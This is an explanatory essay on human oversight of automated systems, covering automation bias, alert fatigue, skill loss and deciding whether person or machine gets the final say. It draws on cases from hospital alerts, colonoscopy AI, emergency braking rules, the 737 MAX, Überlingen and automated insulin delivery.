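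Sending a prediction to a team isn't always enough to prevent deaths. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, researchers randomised whether the rapid response team received alerts about 571 patients. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) found no clear difference in deaths, though a trial of that size could detect only a large effect. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reported on a trial with 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. The software used a heart tracing to estimate each patient's risk of death and warned the doctor directly, which reduced deaths. Warning the person who could change the treatment may have helped, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell.

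CONCERN is the best evidence that information alone can reduce deaths, because the hospitals added no response team and required no particular action. Yet the effect is surprisingly large for an icon that staff could ignore. If the software flagged 80 per cent of the patients who would otherwise have died, and staff noticed 73 per cent of those flags (the rate at which SCREEN's nurses acknowledged alerts), they would have noticed flags for 58 per cent of these patients. Earlier treatment would then have to save about six in ten of that group to cut deaths by 36 per cent.

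Few treatments achieve that just by starting earlier. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, so an unusually large share of the deaths may have been preventable, and the figures of 80 and 73 per cent come from outside the trial. Even so, the calculation suggests the true effect on all deaths is smaller than the headline figure.

A trial could measure the separate effects of the score and the response team's visits by randomly assigning wards to four groups: usual care, a visible score, regular visits from a response team, or both. If the visits alone prevented nearly as many deaths as the combination, hospitals would do better to spend money on nurses than on software. None of the trials described here used this design. The RWJBarnabas and Rutgers researchers are instead trying to improve the prediction by looking for patients whose scores are rising quickly, so that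 the teams can reach them sooner.

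## Can people catch the machine's errors?

People catch some of a machine's errors, but they tend to catch fewer when the machine is usually right, because they have little reason to check it and get little practice working without it. Hospital alerts cause the opposite problem. Most of them are wrong, so staff learn to ignore them. Several remedies seem sensible, but there is little evidence for most of them.

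### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed, but the EDPS reports that she was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep her attention on the road. Uber's setup disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so the driver was the last safeguard.

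*Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. A driver who supervises an automated car for weeks without incident learns, correctly, that nearly every glance at the road was unnecessary. Each glance takes effort, and months may pass before one is needed.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

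Results for ordinary drivers are less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviews research on cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but the findings overall were mixed.

### Following wrong advice and trusting silence

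People show *automation bias* when they follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In both cases, they rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence. A doctor who has a plausible answer tends to stop looking for evidence against it, especially when short of time or unsure of their own expertise.

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while AI software suggested a category for each on the standard scale of suspicion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

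Experience helped, but even the experts did much worse with bad advice. The size of the effect may differ in a clinic, where radiologists can compare earlier images and ask a colleague. They would also see wrong suggestions less often than in the experiment, so they would have less reason to be suspicious.

The second form is harder to notice because no alert appears on the screen. Stanford's ward score missed about four in five of the events it was meant to predict, so a nurse who took the lack of an alert to mean that a patient was safe would be relying on the system where it was least reliable.

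### Learning to ignore alerts

In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at a University of California, San Francisco hospital swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The doctor had entered the dose in the wrong unit. The hospital's software warned both the doctor and a pharmacist of an overdose, and both dismissed the warning, as they did many others every day. The patient had a seizure but survived.

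*Alert fatigue* develops because ignoring alerts usually has no bad consequence. If only one alert in seven is right, as in the ward example earlier, a nurse who skips one has probably saved five minutes without harming anyone. After enough false alarms, people dismiss alerts before reading them, so they no longer distinguish trivial warnings from serious ones.

The same person can have both alert fatigue and automation bias. A nurse may dismiss most alerts and still assume that patients without an alert are fine. Advising staff to "trust the system less" would therefore make them less likely to assume this, but more likely to dismiss alerts.

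The EDPS warns against blaming the person who missed the critical alert. It recommends that investigators ask why the organisation let so many alerts accumulate and whether its procedures specified when staff should intervene. This approach is fair to the pharmacist in San Francisco and more useful than blame, because a replacement would face the same alerts.

### Taking over without knowing what is happening

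Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disengaged, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots lacked *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what a system is doing and what it will do next. People who control a process themselves build this understanding as they work. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

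Investigators also found that the pilots had too little training in flying by hand in such conditions. It is therefore unclear from the crash how much of the failure came from losing track of the situation and how much from lack of practice. The two often occur together, because when a machine does the work, people lose both their running knowledge of the situation and their practice at the task.

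### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained why this combination is so common. She was writing about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aviation. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave people with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.
2. By the time a person takes over, something unusual has usually happened, so the person needs more skill than in normal operation.
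3. Physical skills fade without use. Knowledge fades too, and people learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result.
4. A machine that does the routine work takes away this practice, and the better it works, the less often anyone has to take over.
5. The people who must handle the hardest cases have therefore had the least practice.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual work, which the next generation would not have.

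The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because people can practise outside the job, as pilots do in simulators. Bainbridge recommends simulators but points out that they cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Training for such faults has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that decides faster than they do and takes more factors into account. The person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so it is unclear why that judgement should decide which results are acceptable.

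That conclusion is too strong for a hospital ward, where nurses can see signs that are missing from the software's data. It applies much better to an official who sees only a score and a name.

Most of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to automatic emergency braking either, because the driver does all the routine driving and the machine handles the rare emergency, so the driver's skills stay in use. The argument applies much better to lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which do the routine work and leave the driver to deal with whatever they can't handle.

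### What 18 experiments found

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested whether more automation helps people in normal operation and hurts them when the automation fails. They ranked the conditions in each of 18 experiments from least to most automated, then calculated how each outcome correlated with that ranking. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

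| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was generally associated with better routine performance but worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand. The effect on workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two of the experiments found that more automation made people feel busier. The correlations show the direction of each effect, but a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34 per cent.

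Performance after an automation failure worsened most when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Onnasch and colleagues separately analysed six experiments that included this change. In these, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed because they have to understand the situation to make a choice. If so, a ward alert that leaves treatment to the team is safer than one that recommends a drug.

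The boundary is plausible, but the evidence for its most striking number, the −0.90, is very limited. The results for individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had helped to run both.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected changes in workload or in performance after a failure.

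Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their main objection is that the simulated failure was in the plant rather than in the software that guided the crew. A valve stuck while the software kept working, and software that helps people deal with a stuck valve could easily improve their performance.

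They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' self-ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch when more was automated. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed real differences.

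The objection about the valve is convincing. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment shows that automation can help experts when the plant fails, but it has little bearing on whether they notice when the automation fails. The objection doesn't establish the opposite view for professionals, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open in real workplaces.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

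The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

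| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations with at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and other factors.

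Budzyń and colleagues think continuous exposure to AI may have changed how doctors behave. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. For example, doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively when it was off.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other explanations that the design leaves open: seasonal changes, a different mix of patients and trends over time. After AI arrived, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor used it, so doctors did not pick easier patients for the examinations without AI. But the comparison between the periods before and after AI arrived was not random, and the study had no centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

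The doctors also did 74 per cent more examinations in the second period, with 648 done without AI and 734 with it, for a total of 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without AI in the first. Skill loss could have affected both kinds of examination, but so could a heavier workload or a change in patients.

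The study is a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, though it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. The 2026 review found no other direct evidence on the question. A stronger test would be to introduce AI at randomly chosen centres and track unassisted detection at every centre in the trial for a year or more.

AI might also help train doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later had better quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Still, software that points out missed growths could plausibly help beginners and make experts less attentive.

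### When human correction makes things worse

People also change outputs that were right. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of its correct outputs. The table shows how this reviewer would affect 1,000 decisions by each of two hypothetical machines.

| | Machine wrong 2% of the time | Machine wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the reviewer | 20 | 100 |
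| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 29 | 27 |
| Errors with the reviewer | 39 | 77 |

The same reviewer removes almost a quarter of the worse machine's errors but nearly doubles the better machine's errors. As machines improve, a reviewer has to become much more selective to avoid adding more errors than they remove. To break even with the better machine, this reviewer could change no more than about 1 per cent of its correct outputs.

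People and machines working together can do worse than either would alone. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid reduced performance because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that combining the two naturally gives better results, because the person's slowness can cancel out the machine's speed and the machine's rigidity can limit the person's judgement.

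The table gives all errors equal weight, however. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are fatal and the ones it adds merely cause delays. Using the table also requires knowing how often the machine is wrong in the conditions where people will use it. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white lorry crossing the road against a bright sky, and the Tesla's driver died. A low average error rate is little protection if the errors are concentrated in conditions the designers did not foresee.

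The case for removing the reviewer is therefore strongest when the task is narrow, conditions are stable and the reviewer has no information beyond the machine's output. Someone still has to audit the machine's overall record over time, but they can do that without correcting individual decisions.

### Which remedies are worth trying?

Reducing false alarms directly addresses alert fatigue. Hospitals can raise the alert threshold, suppress repeated alerts about the same patient, or have a remote nurse filter alerts, as Kaiser Permanente did. With a higher threshold, the software misses more patients, and staff who have learned to trust the remaining alerts may be less likely to notice them. Having a nurse filter alerts avoids part of this trade-off but costs money.

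The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that systems display a confidence level with their outputs, so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases. This works only if the confidence level is reliable. In a situation unlike anything in its training data, a system may show high confidence for a wrong answer, which is when the person most needs a warning.

Explanations of the machine's reasoning can also fail to help people catch its errors. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Other research has found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and people have an incentive to be right. A hospital would have to test an explanation on its own staff before assuming that it helps.

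A radiologist can assess a mammogram and enter a conclusion before seeing what the software suggests. The radiologist keeps practising reading mammograms unaided, and the hospital gets a record of how often people change their minds after seeing the software's suggestion and whether the change was an improvement. Recording the person's judgement first is probably the best remedy for automation bias where there is time for it. It takes longer, so it is useless for an emergency brake. It also doesn't suit software that marks growths during a live bowel examination, unless the doctor examines the same stretch twice.

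Some workflows deliberately make people stop and think before they accept an output. At airports, *threat image projection* inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable times, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapon. Screeners become complacent because they rarely see weapons, and the planted images make them see weapons more often. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted images avoid that problem if the system identifies them as tests straight afterwards.

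A second reviewer is another form of friction. If two people each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 9 per cent. But two people who have seen the same wrong suggestion are likely to make the same mistake, so the benefit is greater if each decides before seeing the other's answer. The EDPS describes both this arrangement and the more common one, in which the second person checks the first person's decision.

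Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is too dangerous. The EDPS adds that trainees should see examples of the machine's failures, because research has found that this reduces automation bias.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, which is far more practice than a short period in each shift would provide. If AI did cause the decline, practice alone was not enough to prevent it, and doctors may also need feedback on what they miss.

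### What real oversight requires

The table pairs each of the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight with a case in which an organisation failed to meet it.

| Condition | What the person needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Means of intervening | A control that can stop or change the output in time | A moderator of social media posts has only seconds to judge each one |
| Access to information | Enough understanding and evidence to judge the output | Judges in the Basque Country used a domestic-violence risk score with too little training to interpret it |
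| Freedom to decide | Authority to disagree, without fear of punishment | Advisers to England's exam regulator in 2020 could not change how it used a grading algorithm |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim of preventing harm | Australian welfare staff processed automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume |

The fourth condition depends on the employer's goals, not just the reviewers' character. In the Australian example, staff followed targets their employer had set. A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found something similar among 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

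The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) directs most of its recommendations to employers, advising them to allow enough time for each review, train staff on the system's failures, protect those who disagree with it, and have outsiders audit the oversight process. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. This removes the temptation to install a weak system and assume that staff will correct its errors.

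People may still miss errors even when all four conditions are met. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had the freedom and expertise to disagree with the software, yet many followed it when it was wrong. The conditions give people a fair chance of catching errors, and the EDPS calls for standard ways to measure whether they do.

An organisation can directly measure how well reviewers catch errors by inserting outputs known to be wrong, under safe conditions, and counting how many they reject. It should also count how often they reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. A hospital could run this test on past cases in an afternoon, and would learn more from the result than from a policy stating that a clinician reviews every alert.

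## Who should have the last word when person and machine disagree?

A hospital that knows how often its staff catch wrong outputs, and how often they reject right ones, can estimate whether requiring their approval does more good than harm. By this estimate, the machine should usually have the last word when there are only seconds to act and one action is nearly always right, and the person should have it when there is time to look at evidence the machine lacks. The estimate leaves out other important causes of failure. In the two air disasters described below, people had the power to overrule a machine, but one crew didn't know what the machine was doing and another had no clear rule on which instructions to follow.

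### Acting at once or asking first

Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a way to make this comparison in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). Their criterion uses how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and what each right or wrong decision costs. A simpler version will do for a machine that has just raised an alarm and can either act at once or ask a person to approve. It needs five quantities:

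- *q* is the chance that the alarm is right.
- *F* is the cost of acting needlessly.
- *M* is the cost of not acting on a real hazard.
- *m* is the chance that the person fails to act in time on a real hazard.
- *f* is the chance that the person approves a false alarm.

Acting at once does harm only if the alarm is false. Asking first does harm if the hazard is real and the person fails to act, or if the alarm is false and the person approves it. Acting at once therefore has the lower expected cost when

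(1 − q)F < q·m·M + (1 − q)f·F

and moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − q)(1 − f)F < q·m·M

The left side is the loss from needless actions that a person would have stopped, and the right side is the loss from real hazards that a person would have let through. The numbers below are invented, and the losses have no unit.

| | Emergency braking | Automatic treatment on a ward |
|---|---|---|
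| Chance that the alarm is right (q) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Cost of acting needlessly (F) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of not acting on a real hazard (M) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the person fails to act (m) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the person approves a false alarm (f) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Left side | 0.05 | 3.44 |
| Right side | 72 | 0.7 |
| Cheaper policy | Act at once | Ask first |

The braking result is hard to overturn. If a needless stop were 50 times as harmful, as it might be with a lorry close behind, the left side would still be only 2.5.

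The ward result is much more sensitive to its assumptions. If staff failed to act on 27 per cent of real alerts instead of 5 per cent, the right side would rise to 3.78 and the formula would favour treating patients automatically. Nurses in the SCREEN trial left alerts unacknowledged for 27 per cent of alerted patients, but hardly anyone would conclude that software should start the antibiotics. A hospital with that rate would do better to find out why staff are not acknowledging alerts.

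The formula also shows that asking someone who approves every alarm can only add delay, because their *f* is 1, which makes the left side zero.

### What the formula leaves out

A system can raise a correct alarm but select the wrong remedy, and the formula does not account for that error. The omission hardly matters for an automatic brake, which has only one remedy, but it matters a great deal on a hospital ward, where there are often several.

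The formula also treats each alarm in isolation. With the braking numbers in the table, it would justify an automatic brake that was right only once in 160 activations. Drivers would find a way to disable such a brake or buy another car, so it would not protect them.

The person and the machine may make the same error. If a nurse enters a wrong blood pressure, it will mislead both the software and the doctor who reads the chart. A hospital that measured *f* on ordinary false alarms would overestimate how well its doctors catch these shared errors. Automation bias can raise *f* further.

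The values of *m* and *f* also change over time. If Bainbridge was right that skills fade without use, a person who is never consulted will get worse at the task. When the organisation repeats the calculation a few years later, *m* will be higher and the case for automatic action will look stronger, partly because of the earlier decision to automate.

The formula also omits consent. A patient may refuse a treatment that would probably have helped, and doctors generally have to respect that even if it raises the expected harm. Nor does the formula account for who is harmed, so an injury to the driver behind counts the same as any other. Finally, it omits responsibility, which depends on how much control the person really had.

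### The driver's power over the brake

A driver might be able to switch off automatic emergency braking beforehand, or cancel the braking while it is happening.

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off. NHTSA made an exception for police vehicles, because officers sometimes have to disable a suspect's car with their own or drive in tight formation. The standard also lets the system deactivate itself when braking could be unsafe or the sensors unreliable, for example when the car is towing a trailer or a pickup has a snowplough attached. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may also switch off automatic braking as a side effect. In all these cases a warning light must come on. Automatic braking must be active again the next time the driver starts the car, except in a low-range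 four-wheel-drive mode for off-road use.

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the counterpart that carmakers follow in Europe, allows an off-switch. In its original version, switching off must take at least two deliberate actions and be impossible above 10 km/h. Here too, the system comes back on the next time the car starts.

The UN regulation also requires a way for the driver to cancel the braking. The driver can do this with any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as steering, pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Each manufacturer must list the actions that count. The parallel regulation for lorries and buses contains the same principle. The US ban covers only controls meant to switch the system off, so as worded it does not apply to a steering wheel or an accelerator.

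Drivers have very little time to override automatic emergency braking. When the system can predict a crash with another car early enough, the UN regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the braking starts. For a pedestrian, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking. Many drivers could therefore interrupt the braking only after it had begun.

Whether the power to cancel reduces harm depends on how often drivers cancel correct activations. With the invented figures above, 100 of every 1,000 activations are needless. If drivers cancel half of these, they prevent 50 units of harm, but cancelling just one of the 900 correct activations causes 100 units. If a needless stop caused 50 units of harm instead of 1, drivers would prevent 2,500 units, and they could cancel up to 25 correct activations before the power to cancel did more harm than good.

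A driver who cancels automatic braking by steering around the obstacle has not made a mistake, which is a strong argument for letting steering interrupt the braking. Letting the accelerator interrupt it is riskier, because a startled driver can press the wrong pedal.

### Should drivers have an off-switch?

Carmakers wanted NHTSA to permit an off-switch for automatic emergency braking. In their petitions against the standard, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Volkswagen listed situations where automatic braking could be a nuisance or a danger, including racetracks, parades, off-road driving and support cars in cycling races. A kayak on the roof might overhang the windscreen and set off the brakes. Car dealers had earlier cited a survey in which only 59 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their emergency braking.

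Several American cities, including Philadelphia and Houston, opposed a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking because it would reduce the safety benefit. NHTSA agreed and said that engineers should prevent false activations by building better systems, and that a well-designed system would detect a kayak overhanging the car. Carmakers may omit automatic braking from racing cars, but not from those made for public roads.

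The best evidence in this dispute came from Volkswagen, which had data covering more than 12 million trips and over 30,000 cars in Europe with an off-switch that met the UN regulation. Drivers switched off emergency braking more than ten times in only 0.2 per cent of the cars. The petitioners calculated that drivers switched it off on fewer than one trip in 20,000, and concluded that allowing a switch would do little harm. NHTSA (2024) answered that roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe, but gave no American figures.

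Volkswagen's figures also weaken the case that drivers need a switch, since so few of them used it. But the drivers who do need one may need it badly, and promised engineering improvements don't help someone whose present car keeps braking at a kayak. On this evidence the UN arrangement seems the better compromise, because it lets drivers switch the system off when it causes a problem and later restores the protection. That judgement would change if American drivers switched the system off much more often than Europeans do.

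A ban on switching off emergency braking may not stop determined drivers, because in some cars switching off electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, may also switch off emergency braking. The Alliance warned that drivers who wanted to turn off one system would turn off both. NHTSA replied that manufacturers decide whether to link the two, and that emergency braking comes back on the next time the car is started. The UN's vehicle experts have been working on the same loophole. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a 2026 proposal would require at least two deliberate actions to switch off stability control wherever this also disables emergency braking.

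The introduction to the UN regulation says that false braking should not happen so often that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. Regulators are still working on this problem. The documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* include a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

### Four systems outside the car

The same questions about power, information and time arise in aviation and medicine. The table describes four cases, two of which ended in disaster.

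| System | Who could override whom | What the person knew | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX | Software moved the tail against the pilots' wishes; the pilots could reverse the movement or cut the power | Nothing about MCAS, at the time of the first crash | About 10 seconds |
| Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 | Software takes over the controls; the pilot can cancel | How close the ground is, if conscious | A second or two |
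| Collision advisories at Überlingen | The crew could refuse both the advisory and the controller | Two opposite instructions | 36 seconds |
| Automated insulin delivery | Software changes the dose; the user can add insulin or switch to manual | A new glucose reading every five minutes | Minutes to hours |

#### MCAS

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time.

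On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings throughout Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

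The pilots formally had the last word. They could reverse the tail movement with a thumb switch on the control column, or cut power to the tail's motor with another pair of switches. But MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction with the thumb switch. Pulling back on the column had stopped automatic tail movements on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while other alarms sounded.

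Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that Boeing's own tests had shown a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, overrode the system by cutting power to the motor, and landed safely.

An average value of *q* would have been useless here, because MCAS may have been right nearly every time its sensor worked, but every activation was wrong once the sensor had failed. Boeing's redesigned system compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

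#### Ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a hard turn. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

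*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) lists the developers' priorities for the system in order: do no harm, avoid getting in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when hardly any pilot would still be intending to pull up. Waiting keeps *q* high, which matters because an unwanted climb during an attack could be dangerous.

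In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness. The US Air Force later declassified a video that shows this. No warning could have saved him, since an unconscious pilot has an *m* of 1. Had he been awake, he could have cancelled the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. That override carries little risk in such cases because an unconscious pilot cannot press the switch by mistake.

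#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in their 2004 report. A Swiss controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend.

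One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew kept descending, and so did the DHL crew, who were following their own advisory. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on his equipment. His screen did not show the advisories, so he did not know he was contradicting one. The BFU also found that the rules on what to do in such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory.

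The Tupolev's crew had thirty-six seconds, far longer than a driver gets, and noticed the disagreement, but they had no clear rule for settling it. The formula involves only one person and one machine, so it leaves out the main danger. The planes collided because one crew followed the machine and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the advisories, they would have passed safely. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller says the opposite. Even if a controller sometimes has the better plan, a rule that every crew follows is safer than leaving each crew to choose.

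#### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can lower their blood glucose enough to make them unconscious or kill them. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and software adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested one for six months in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among the 112 people who used it, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent. It stayed at 59 per cent among the 56 people who had a sensor and a pump without the automation. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day.

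The insulin pump's software has more authority to reduce insulin than to add it. It may cut the background flow whenever it predicts that glucose will fall too low, but it may add a correction dose at most once an hour. This is because nobody can take insulin back out of the body, whereas a short interruption is easy to make up for. Users still tell the software when they are about to eat, because injected insulin works too slowly for the software to wait until glucose rises.

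Asking the user to approve every change in insulin delivery would make little sense, since the changes continue all night. But the user is still needed to replace faulty equipment, which software can't do. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the part that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed. The trial was too small to measure any effect on deaths.

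### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong with an automated system, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

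The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But US investigators concluded that the driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. She therefore had some real control, although Uber had designed her job badly.

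People often argue that a person should have the last word because somebody has to be answerable. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. The hospital and the software company may then blame each other when a patient is injured. Naming one responsible person in advance avoids this, and gives that person a reason to check the machine's work. United States aviation law, for example, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and direct responsibility for it.

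The reply is a good argument for naming somebody, but not necessarily the person nearest to the machine. The American rule is fair to pilots only if their authority is real. The Lion Air crew formally had final authority, but the people who could most easily have prevented the crash were those who had decided, long before, to make MCAS rely on one sensor and to leave it out of the manual.

Courts can hold people responsible even if they were not at the controls. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company Skyguide, three of them managers, over the Überlingen collision. The controller had been killed in 2004 by a man who lost his wife and children in the crash. But so many people contribute to a design in a large company that it can be hard to prove any one of them guilty. The only individual US prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a Boeing technical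 pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

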